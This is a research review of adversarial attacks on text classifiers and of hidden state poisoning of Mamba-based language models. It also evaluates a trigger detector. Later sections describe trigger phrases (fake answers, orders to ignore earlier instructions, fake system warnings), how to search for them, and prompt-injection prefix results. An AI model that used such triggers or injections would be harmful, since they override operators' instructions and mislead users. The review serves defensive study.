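Other results in the same study suggest that recurrence itself is unlikely to be the cause. In 36 of 54 experiments with GRUs and LSTMs on randomly generated rules, the extracted automaton was identical to the true rule. These networks can therefore learn some rules correctly, although agreement between the automaton and the map does not prove that the network follows the rule on every string. Weiss and colleagues did not test networks without recurrence. Their counterexamples reveal errors an attacker could use, but they do not measure resistance to small changes, because they were not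 made by slightly altering strings that the network had classified correctly.

The "nobody" attack of Wallace and colleagues does compare architectures, and it worked about as well on attention without recurrence as on LSTMs.

### Sensitivity to single changes

Architecture may still influence which rules a network tends to learn. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared the sensitivity of LSTMs and transformers, meaning how readily the output changes when one input bit flips. With weights drawn uniformly at random, transformers were much less sensitive than LSTMs. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers also learned a few specific functions from noisy inputs more reliably than LSTMs did.

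*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. For long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only with finely tuned weights, and small changes to them greatly increase the error. The paper cautions that a preference for low sensitivity is not always an advantage on real data. One of the GRUs that Weiss and colleagues trained learned to accept only strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Changing any character of an accepted string makes it invalid, so a correct network has to be sensitive. A sentiment classifier likewise has to respond when someone deletes "not".

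Average sensitivity is also a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is to an attacker who can choose where to edit. If a classifier relies on one word in a 100-word text, changing a word at random affects the answer at most 1% of the time, but an attacker who finds that word may succeed every time. This case is realistic, since *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) finds that the outputs of three transformers (GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa) depend on a small subset of their inputs, and that average sensitivity does not fully explain this.

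### Whether the size of the embedding matters

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, attribute much of the vulnerability to the number of coordinates in each word's embedding. For each of two datasets, they trained ten LSTM classifiers with embeddings of 100 to 1,100 coordinates. They altered texts to fool each model, using an attack based on TextFooler, and then tested all ten models on them:

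| Texts | Accuracy before | On texts altered against the same model | On texts altered against another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 91–95% | 22–33% | 68–86% |
| Tweets | 78.6–82.0% | 56.4–67.0% | 65.0–74.8% |

They conclude that an attack works well only when the embedding dimensions match. But each dataset had only one model per dimension, so whenever the dimensions matched, the attack was tested on the same model it was made for. A second LSTM with 100-dimensional embeddings, trained from a different random start, might have resisted the texts made to fool the first as well as one with 1,100 dimensions.

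The IMDB results also give little sign that closeness in dimension matters. The model with 900 coordinates kept 82% accuracy on texts altered against the 950-coordinate model but only 71% on texts altered against the 100-coordinate model. Larger embeddings did not make models easier to fool either. Accuracy under direct attack showed no clear trend on IMDB, and on tweets it rose from 56.4% with 100 coordinates to 65.4% with 1,100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues included one transformer, DistilBERT, but measured only its accuracy on unaltered texts, so they did not test whether the link holds for other architectures.

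*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) has the control that their study lacks. It trained two models with identical settings from different random starts, measured how often texts that fooled one also fooled the other, and subtracted this rate from its other results. After this correction, differences in how models split text into tokens had the greatest effect on transfer, followed by architecture, type of embedding and model size. This ranking held for every attack and dataset in the study. But it describes how similar two models' weaknesses are, not how weak either model is, since two equally fragile models can fail on different texts.

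There is better evidence that embeddings affect robustness itself. Dong and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM on frozen embeddings from a defended model, and it kept most of that model's protection. The position of words in the embedding space therefore matters a great deal for robustness to synonym substitutions, whatever the effect of the number of dimensions.

### LSTMs against self-attention

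Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared LSTMs and transformers directly. For sentiment, they tested three classifiers on Yelp reviews: a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer on top (90.7% accuracy on unaltered reviews), a pretrained BERT (93.7%), and a smaller three-layer BERT without pretraining (87.3%).

The attacks replaced one word in each of 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly. The greedy attacks found the most influential word by blanking out each word in turn, then looked for a replacement that changed the label. One version accepted any word, and the other chose the replacement that moved the model's vector for the whole sentence least. The table shows success rates:

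| Attack | LSTM | BERT without pretraining | Pretrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word and replacement | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Synonym from a list | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Replace the word with the lowest attention | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Replace the word with the highest attention | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Greedy, any replacement | 79% | 53% | 52% |
| Greedy, similar sentence vector | 78% | 53% | 50% |

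The BERT model without pretraining is the most useful comparison, because pretraining cannot explain its advantage over the LSTM. It was harder to fool with synonyms and with both greedy attacks, even though it was less accurate on unaltered reviews. It did worse than the LSTM only when the attack replaced the word with the lowest attention. Pretraining made almost no difference to the greedy attacks but reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 15% to 6%. The pretrained model was also larger, which may have contributed to that reduction.

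However, many of the greedy replacements changed what the review meant. When people read texts altered by the similar-vector attack, they gave the original label only 52.1% of the time if the attack targeted the LSTM, which is close to chance, and 68.8% if it targeted BERT. If we count only those shares of the successful attacks, the LSTM failed on about 41 reviews instead of 78, and BERT on about 34 instead of 50. This rough correction shrinks the gap from 28 reviews to about 7. Hsieh and colleagues do not report human labels for the synonym attack, where the replacements should have preserved meaning better.

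The same pattern appeared on two other tasks. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the greedy attacks succeeded on 95% of examples for an LSTM and 75% for BERT, while attacks using synonyms succeeded on 63% and 56%. This test did not include BERT without pretraining, which was not accurate enough, so it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

In translation, attacks meant to force a chosen word into the output succeeded on 27.5% of sentences for an LSTM and 10.5% for a transformer. One typing error per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score from 25.1 to 13.4 and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves but used a published transformer, so differences in training may explain part of the result.

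### Why attention might contain a change

Hsieh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. A self-attention layer compares the words at positions i and j with a score, and a change Δx to word j alters that score as follows:

```
s_ij           = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j
change in s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx
```

For each other position i, only the score that compares it with the altered word changes. If the embeddings have length 1 and point in random directions in d dimensions, the average size of this change is at most:

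```
||W_Q|| ||W_K|| ||Δx|| / √d
```

With 400 dimensions and all three lengths equal to 1, the bound is 0.05. A recurrent network, by contrast, passes the change into every later state.

However, Hsieh and colleagues' argument compares a bound on the size of the change in attention scores with a count of the affected states in the recurrent network. A change can reach seventy later states but fade to almost nothing on the way. Self-attention also passes the altered word's value to every other position, in proportion to the attention it receives, and further layers spread the effect. Trained embeddings don't point in random directions either, and an attacker can search for the replacement that does the most harm.

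After a one-word attack on a review, the embeddings inside the LSTM changed by an average of 83% of their original length, compared with 56% in BERT. This gives some support to the idea that recurrence itself makes the LSTM more vulnerable. But this BERT was pretrained, so the difference may not come only from its use of attention instead of recurrence.

### Tokens, pretraining and size

A comparison from 2026 suggests that tokens can matter more than recurrence. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, tested five detectors of fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. They measured the loss in F1, a score that combines the share of fraudulent messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives the loss as a share of each model's original score, under the most intense version of each attack:

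| Model | Disguised characters | Altered spacing | Switching language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| XGBoost | 99% | 91% | 25% |
| CNN with bidirectional LSTM | 49% | 72% | 27% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% | 3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% | 5% |

Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and here they used word frequencies as input. They have no hidden state, yet their performance fell more than the recurrent model's when the attack disguised characters or altered spacing. All three models depend on recognising whole words. The two transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, split words into pieces and can still use the pieces the attack leaves intact. They had also been pretrained on many languages, which probably explains why switching between English and Swahili hardly affected them.

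Chiuseni and colleagues attacked the transformers differently, changing only the ten tokens with the highest attention. In preliminary tests, the general attacks lowered the transformers' scores by less than 3%, so this difference does not explain their advantage. A greater limitation is that the test set had only about 71 fraudulent messages. The study also has no LSTM that reads word pieces and no transformer without pretraining, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed.

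Recurrence makes less difference when models read the same kind of token. TextFooler reduced both a word-level LSTM and a word-level CNN to very low accuracy. DeepWordBug also compared the two architectures, but one model read words and the other read characters. Among models that read whole words, the best evidence that recurrence increases vulnerability is the LSTM's weaker result in Jia and colleagues' certification tests, but that result may reflect the difficulty of training with loose bounds.

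Pretrained models are still vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) attacked widely used classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found success rates of 30% to 78%. The synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS were the most successful. The effect of model size is less clear, because the larger models in these comparisons usually also had more pretraining.

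### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled experiment would give every classifier the same tokens, starting embeddings and training texts, and change only the layer that combines the words, which could be an LSTM, a CNN, self-attention, or an average that ignores order. The models would have about the same number of parameters, and researchers would train each one from several random initializations. They would then repeat the experiment with different tokens and embeddings, with larger models, and with all the models pretrained on the same text.

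The attack should search for altered texts separately for each model, with the same permitted replacements and number of queries. The number of words it has to change would be a better measure than its success rate, because a strong attack can reduce every model to almost zero accuracy. People would also need to label the altered texts, since human ratings changed the comparison so much in Hsieh and colleagues' study.

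If recurrence is the main cause, an attacker should need fewer changes to the text to fool the LSTM than to fool the other models, whichever tokens and embeddings the models use. If the training data are the main cause, all the architectures should fail on similar texts, and correcting the data should make them all more robust. If the word representation matters most, replacing the tokens or embeddings should affect robustness more than replacing the LSTM.

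A further test could use a forward-reading LSTM that averages its states. After a successful one-word attack, researchers would keep the altered state at the changed word but replace all later states with those from the original text. If the model still gave the wrong answer, the altered state at that word would be enough to cause the error. If it gave the right answer, the error would depend on changes the recurrence had carried into later states.

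## Attacks on the memory of state space language models

Some language models with tens of billions of parameters now rely on state space models (SSMs). The linear state update of an SSM lets hardware process long training texts in parallel. The linear update also makes the model's rate of forgetting easy to calculate, and in 2026 three researchers at Ghent University used this to design an attack on the model's memory.

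### How the current token sets what survives

Mamba, the SSM that most of this research concerns, is a stack of blocks, each with its own hidden state. A block updates its state and computes its output y_t like this:

```
h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

A_t is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so each entry of the state keeps some share of its previous value. The current token determines that share through a step size, Δ_t. For a single entry of the state, with a negative number a and weights w and b from training, the equations are:

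```
Δ_t = log(1 + exp(w x_t))
A_t = exp(Δ_t a)
B_t = b (exp(Δ_t a) − 1) / a
```

With a = −1 and b = 1, the old value keeps a share of exp(−Δ_t) and the new token gets the rest. A token with a step of 0.05 keeps 95% of the old state and gives itself a weight of 5%. A token with a step of 2.3 keeps 10% and gives itself 90%. The difference grows quickly over several tokens:

```
six tokens with retention 0.95:   0.95^6 ≈ 0.74
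six tokens with retention 0.1:    0.1^6  = 0.000001
```

An LSTM's forget gate does a similar job, but it depends on the previous hidden state as well as the current token, so how much a given word erases varies with the text before it. In Mamba's first block, retention depends only on the current token and, through a short convolution, on its neighbours. An attacker can therefore look for tokens that erase the first block's state without knowing the rest of the text. This does not hold for later blocks, because their inputs depend on the whole text so far.

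A linear update also makes it harder to attack a model through a small early change that grows as the model reads on. In the scalar tanh network with w = 1.5, an initial difference of 0.02 between two states grew to 1.72. In Mamba's first block, the difference between two texts' states can only shrink once the texts continue with the same words. An attacker can still try to erase what the state holds.

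### Recent text outweighs distant text

SSMs lose information from distant text even without an attack. Wang and colleagues, who showed how much Mamba depends on the last pixels of an image, found the same pattern in two related models, RWKV and H3. Noise in the last 32 of 1,024 pixels cut RWKV's accuracy from 47% to 15% and H3's from 65% to 57%, while noise in the first 32 lowered each model's accuracy by less than one point. They also replaced a quarter of each image's pixels with pixels from a picture of a horse. The SSMs were much more likely to classify the image as a horse when the replaced pixels came last.

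Wang and colleagues tested language models by hiding a false statement in a long document and asking for it back. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a state space model, retrieved the statement more reliably when it was near the end. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well at every position. Wang and colleagues warn that users could get around a system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the input, by adding their own instructions at the end, though they did not test this on a language model.

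They also argue that further training cannot solve the problem, because the exponential fading is part of the design. But training affects how fast the state fades. With a retention of 0.95 per token, almost nothing is left after 1,000 tokens, whereas with 0.999, 37% remains. Their theorem therefore does not show that a particular model will forget its system prompt within a conversation of ordinary length.

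### The argument for hidden state poisoning

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, studied whether a short phrase can make a model forget what came before it. They published the work in January 2026 and later revised it. They call the phrase a trigger, and the attacker places it after the information that the model will need. Their argument has four steps:

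1. Choose a set of tokens that all keep at most a share ρ of every entry in the state, where ρ is less than 1.
2. After L of these tokens, the old state has shrunk to at most ρ^L times its original size.
3. End the trigger with the token that adds the largest new contribution, of size m.
4. Make the trigger long enough for this contribution to exceed what remains of the old state:

```
L > log(||h|| / m) / (−log ρ)
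```

Suppose the old state is 100 times as large as the new contribution. Three tokens are enough if ρ is 0.1, but the attacker needs 90 if ρ is 0.95.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because every token in Mamba has a retention below 1 and so any long enough text meets the conditions, even a harmless one. The attack is only interesting if some tokens in a trained model have a retention far below 1. Also, ρ is the highest retention of any entry, so a single entry that fades slowly makes the required trigger much longer.

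Le Mercier and colleagues searched for short triggers in Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 blocks. They built each trigger one token at a time, trying 1,000 random tokens at each step. For each candidate, they compared the first block's state after an abstract followed by the trigger with its state after the trigger alone, and they kept the token that made the two most similar. Their best six-token trigger reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, so the abstract barely changed the state's direction. They describe this as a black-box attack, although the search has to read the hidden state.

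A genetic search pushed the similarity above 0.998, but most of the triggers it found damaged the model's answers less than plain English phrases that the researchers had written by hand. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that overwriting the first block is necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack. The experiment shows that it is not sufficient but does not test whether it is necessary.

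### The retrieval test

To measure the damage, they built a benchmark from 120 abstracts of recent machine learning papers, with two true-or-false questions about each. The model reads the abstract in question, then a trigger, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions. Some prompts also contain a warning at the start to disregard any order to forget, or a reminder just before the questions that names the abstract to remember. Guessing would be right half the time, so the benchmark rescales accuracy:

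```
score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)
```

An accuracy of 50% or less gives a score of 0, and an accuracy of 100% gives 1. The table shows the scores of Mamba-2.8b and of Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size that its developers trained on the same data:

| Trigger | Mamba | Mamba with reminder | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.275 | 0.033 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.200 | 0.217 | 0.071 |
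| Fake answer about spam, then fake user request to forget | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Fake answer that it must forget | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.042 |
| Fake report of memory loss, then fake error | 0.017 | 0.150 | 0.004 |
| Fake answer that it has no memory | 0.067 | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| Fake answer that the text is dangerous and must go | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.054 |
| Fake system warning about spam | 0.183 | 0.275 | 0.017 |

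Without a warning or reminder, the triggers reduced Mamba's score by an average of 62%, which corresponds to a drop in raw accuracy from about 62% to 55%. Across all four versions of the prompt, Mamba answered 61.5% of 960 questions correctly without a trigger, which is clearly better than guessing. Five of the seven triggers lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The fake spam warning and the order to ignore earlier instructions each lowered it by less than two points.

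Mamba's low starting score is not surprising, because the model processes six unrelated abstracts, totaling more than 1,500 tokens, after the one it has to remember. An entry of the state would have to retain about 99.96% of its value at each token to keep half of it that long. The trigger causes damage in addition to this ordinary forgetting.

Le Mercier and colleagues argue that the weakness is specific to SSMs because the triggers did not harm transformers. Pythia offers little evidence for this, since it was barely better than guessing and its accuracy had little room to fall. They therefore added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that scored 1.000 without a trigger and never less than 0.983 with one. But SmolLM3 had been trained to follow instructions and Mamba had not. A model that answers every question correctly may also have enough margin to withstand a disruption that would change the answers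 of a model near the guessing rate. The researchers know of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size with open weights for a fairer comparison.

They describe the damage as irreversible, but the results with the reminder cast some doubt on this. When the prompt contained a trigger, Mamba's average score was 0.165 with the reminder and 0.091 without it. The reminder comes after the trigger and gives only the abstract's title, so it could not have helped if the trigger had erased everything else. However, the increase amounts to less than four points of accuracy. The warning at the start lowered Mamba's score even without a trigger, from 0.242 to 0.192.

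The content of a trigger seems to matter less than its format. In a larger search, the most damaging trigger, a fake answer stating that the model had deleted the earlier text, reduced accuracy by 7.5 points. An almost identical fake answer stating that the model had safely stored the text still lowered it by 5.4 points, so the claim of deletion does not fully explain the damage to Mamba. The tokens in these answers may have low retention, as the theory predicts. Alternatively, the model may treat the earlier text as finished because a fake answer looks like the end of a conversation, an error that a transformer could also make.

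The revised study also describes a scoring fault that can make a harmless trigger look highly damaging. When a trigger has a certain pattern of exclamation marks, a program that separates the answer from the prompt by counting characters removes the first letter of each answer, leaving "rue" or "alse", and scores every answer as wrong. For the fake spam warning, this gives an accuracy of 0% instead of the correct 59.7%. The fault affected 38 of the 146 triggers in the larger search, and Le Mercier and colleagues excluded them from their analysis.

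### Mamba-2 and the middle blocks

Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, divides its state into groups called heads and uses a single retention value for each head. A token with low retention therefore erases a whole head at once, but an attacker has to find tokens that do this in many heads. The argument for poisoning still applies because it only requires retention below 1.

The experiments on Mamba-2 are less convincing. With the reminder in place, the model scored only 0.117 without a trigger, or about 56% accuracy. Three of the seven triggers raised its score and four lowered it. Le Mercier and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to propose new triggers based on the results of earlier ones. Of the 95 triggers it tried, 37 reduced the score to 0, and all 37 contained a fake answer.

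A score of 0 only means that accuracy was 50% or lower. A model that guessed every answer would get that result on about half of all triggers, and Mamba-2 was not far above guessing to begin with. The most damaging triggers lowered its accuracy to 45.8%, but a search that keeps the triggers with the lowest scores will also keep some that scored low by chance. Testing the 37 triggers on new questions would show how much of the effect is real.

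Le Mercier and colleagues also measured the length of the output vector of each later block in the original Mamba, at the token right after the trigger. They report that longer outputs in blocks 28 to 37 went with lower benchmark scores. The correlation was strongest in block 29, at −0.97, and they say that the output length there explains nearly all the variation in performance.

Their own tables do not support such a close link. The fake spam warning produced the longest output in block 29, at 12.06 compared with 9.49 for no trigger, but it lowered accuracy by less than two points. The correlation for block 29, calculated from the benchmark table, is only between −0.1 and −0.4, depending on whether the prompt included the warning and the reminder. Giving the spam warning a score of 0, as the faulty program would have done, changes the correlation for prompts with the reminder to −0.97.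 The published figure may therefore date from before the correction.

Separate evidence also suggests that the middle blocks matter. In another genetic search, the researchers looked for triggers that made block 29's output as long as possible. The best one, a meaningless string, reduced Mamba's score to 0.117, and they report that it did more damage than six of their seven plain-language triggers. Other studies they cite also found that Mamba stores and retrieves facts largely in its middle layers. However, changing the input can affect many blocks at once. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that a causal test would need to keep the text the same and change only the length of block 29's output.

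### Hybrids of Mamba and attention

Many of the largest models with Mamba blocks also contain attention layers, which might use the earlier tokens to recover information that the Mamba blocks have lost. Le Mercier and colleagues tested two such hybrids. Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters, 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers.

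The plain-language triggers had no effect on Jamba, whose score never fell below 0.992. Nemotron scored 0.892 without a trigger and at least 0.900 with six of the seven. The seventh, a fake spam warning, reduced its score to 0.683, but its accuracy was still 84%. These results suggest even a few attention layers protect a model well in this test, though both models had also been trained to follow instructions.

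One trigger, found by a genetic search on Mamba, did reduce Jamba's score to 0. It contained a special token that marks the end of a document. The same trigger also reduced Pythia's score to 0, although that score was already low. Pythia is a pure transformer, yet the study's abstract presents Jamba's collapse as a weakness that pure transformers do not share. SmolLM3 and two Llama transformers resisted the trigger, and the hybrid Nemotron resisted a similar one. A model may have learned to disregard everything before an end-of-document marker, which has nothing to do with recurrence. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this trigger probably exploits more than the hidden state, and they base their claim about hybrids on a different experiment.

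That experiment used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside a text that the model is processing for someone else. For example, a model that is checking a message for spam might find an instruction in it to do another task. The researchers used an existing benchmark with three kinds of task and tested several prefixes in front of the hidden instruction. The table gives the success rate of the attack, where 1 is complete success:

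| Prefix | Jamba | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape character | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake completed answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

Le Mercier and colleagues focus on the combined prefix, which resembles their triggers. It multiplied the success rate by 1.52 on Jamba and 1.27 on Llama 8B, but lowered it on Llama 70B. They take this as clean evidence of a weakness specific to SSMs.

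The results for individual prefixes suggest that the difference between the two models may come from how their developers trained them to treat suspicious orders, rather than from how they store text. A fake completed answer multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and Llama 70B, although the increase in percentage points was larger on Jamba (22 against 13). The combined prefix failed on Llama 70B because, as the researchers note in a footnote, it included the order to ignore earlier instructions, which made that model much less likely to follow the injected one.

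The experiment also does not measure memory. The hidden instruction comes right after the prefix, so a model can follow it while still remembering the original task. To show that poisoning helps a prompt injection, researchers would have to check whether the model can still recall the original instructions after an attack succeeds. Comparing Jamba with a transformer that had the same training data and instruction training would also help.

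### Detecting poisoned text

The same team built a detector for these triggers, which Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, presented in March 2026. It screens a document before any other language model reads it:

1. Mamba-2.8b reads the document, and the detector records the outputs of 26 of its 64 blocks at every token.
2. The detector describes each token with 409 numbers. Of these, 45 are individual output values that differed between triggers and normal text. The rest are summary statistics for each block, such as the average and the largest value.
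3. A decision-tree model, XGBoost, uses these numbers to estimate how likely the token is to belong to a trigger.
4. The detector flags the document if any token's estimate is above a threshold.

The researchers imagined a company that uses a language model to screen job applications. They took 2,483 résumés and made two extra copies of each, one with one or two triggers at random positions and one with similar but supposedly harmless phrases in the same places. There were 15 triggers in all. The main version of the detector uses only the 200 most informative numbers for each token, and the table gives its F1 score for whole documents:

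| Triggers missing from the training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| One at a time (average) | 96.9% |
| All direct orders to forget or ignore | 94.3% |
| All fake system and error messages | 98.3% |
| All special tokens and wording about security or deleted memory | 82.2% |

The last three rows average 91.6%, the researchers' reported result for structurally new triggers. In the hardest case, the detector caught 83% of poisoned résumés and flagged about 9% of clean ones. If one résumé in 100 were poisoned, about one flagged résumé in 12 would be a real attack. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore recommend that a person check every flagged document, especially since ordinary features such as semicolons and the word "I" caused some of the false alarms.

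Even the scores for new triggers are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold for each test that worked best on the test documents. A company could not do this for a trigger it had never seen, and the researchers acknowledge that a threshold chosen on known triggers would miss more new ones.

It is also unclear whether CLASP detects damage to memory or a certain kind of wording. Its 15 "harmful" triggers include the order to ignore earlier instructions and the fake spam warning, neither of which had a significant effect on Mamba in the revised poisoning study. Its "harmless" phrases include the fake answer about safely storing the text, which lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points. A detector that measured memory loss should have trouble separating these two groups, yet CLASP separates them almost perfectly. It may have learned how Mamba represents statements about forgetting.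 Such a detector would still catch many real attacks, but an attacker could evade it with a trigger that does not mention forgetting.

Le Mercier and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the CLASP detector and keeps changing a trigger until it passes. All the test triggers were written by hand, so the results do not show whether CLASP would catch strings from an automated search. The researchers tested CLASP only on résumés.

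### Changing the model

A developer could instead make the state harder to erase. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing one entry of A_t at 1 and another at 0, and learning the rest during training. The part of the state multiplied by 1 never fades, while the part multiplied by 0 holds only the current token. This raised the average accuracy of a four-layer Mamba from 71.6% to 93.4% on a task in which the model reads pairs of items and then has to recall the partner of one of them.

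They did not test the change against attacks. It would invalidate the current poisoning argument, because ρ could no longer be below 1, but the memory would still be vulnerable. An entry that never fades adds up everything the model reads, so a trigger could outweigh the old information with a large new contribution.

Adversarial training is another option. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) applied it to five models, though for image classification rather than language. The models read each image as a sequence of pixels, and the attacker could change every pixel slightly. S4, DSS, S5 and Mamba are SSMs without attention, while Mega combines a simple SSM with attention.

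The researchers compared several training methods. One, PGD-AT, trains the model on perturbed images. Another, TRADES, trains it on normal images and penalises any difference between its answers to the normal and perturbed versions. The table gives accuracy on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods:

| Model | PGD-AT: no attack | PGD-AT: attack | TRADES: no attack | TRADES: attack |
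|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7% | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 64.9% | 31.7% | 65.1% | 32.6% |
| S5 | 53.9% | 28.9% | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| Mamba | 58.7% | 33.1% | 60.9% | 29.9% |
| Mega (with attention) | 72.5% | 25.8% | 71.0% | 37.5% |

With ordinary training, every model's accuracy fell below 1% under this attack, so both methods helped a great deal. They also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6 to 17 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that adding attention gives the best balance between accuracy and robustness. That is true with TRADES, but with PGD-AT, Mega was the least robust of the five models and Mamba the most.

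Mega also overfitted to the perturbed training images. Its accuracy under the attack used for PGD-AT peaked at 40.5% after 39 passes through the training data and then fell to 30.7%, even though it kept improving on the training images. A developer using PGD-AT would need to stop training early.

To find out why attention helped, Qi and colleagues measured how much each part of a model increased or reduced the difference between a normal image and its perturbed version. The SSM part increased the difference in all five models, by more than fortyfold in Mamba trained with TRADES. Attention reduced the difference, by more than 90% on training images and about 60% on test images after PGD-AT.

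As the step size Δ_t approaches 0, exp(Δ_t a) approaches 1, so B_t approaches 0. This contradicts the proposed explanation for Mamba's result, which is that B_t can become infinitely large as the step size approaches 0. The fortyfold increase was measured, but it needs another explanation.

Their account of attention has better support. They suspected that attention helped by adjusting the size of the SSM's outputs, so they added a small module that does only this:

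```
new y_t = σ(L_1 y_t) ⊙ y_t + σ(L_2 y_t)
```

Here L_1 and L_2 are learned linear functions, and σ can be any of three standard activation functions. With the best of the three, DSS trained with TRADES reached 37.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 32.6% without the module and 37.5% for Mega. The module works on one position at a time and cannot look back at earlier ones, so in this experiment a model could get most of the benefit of attention without direct access to the past. Such a module would probably do little against hidden state poisoning, because the information has already gone from the state.

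It is also uncertain how well adversarial training would work for SSMs that read text, where an attacker replaces or inserts whole tokens. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) proposes trying it on RWKV and describes the model's behaviour under attack as not yet well understood.
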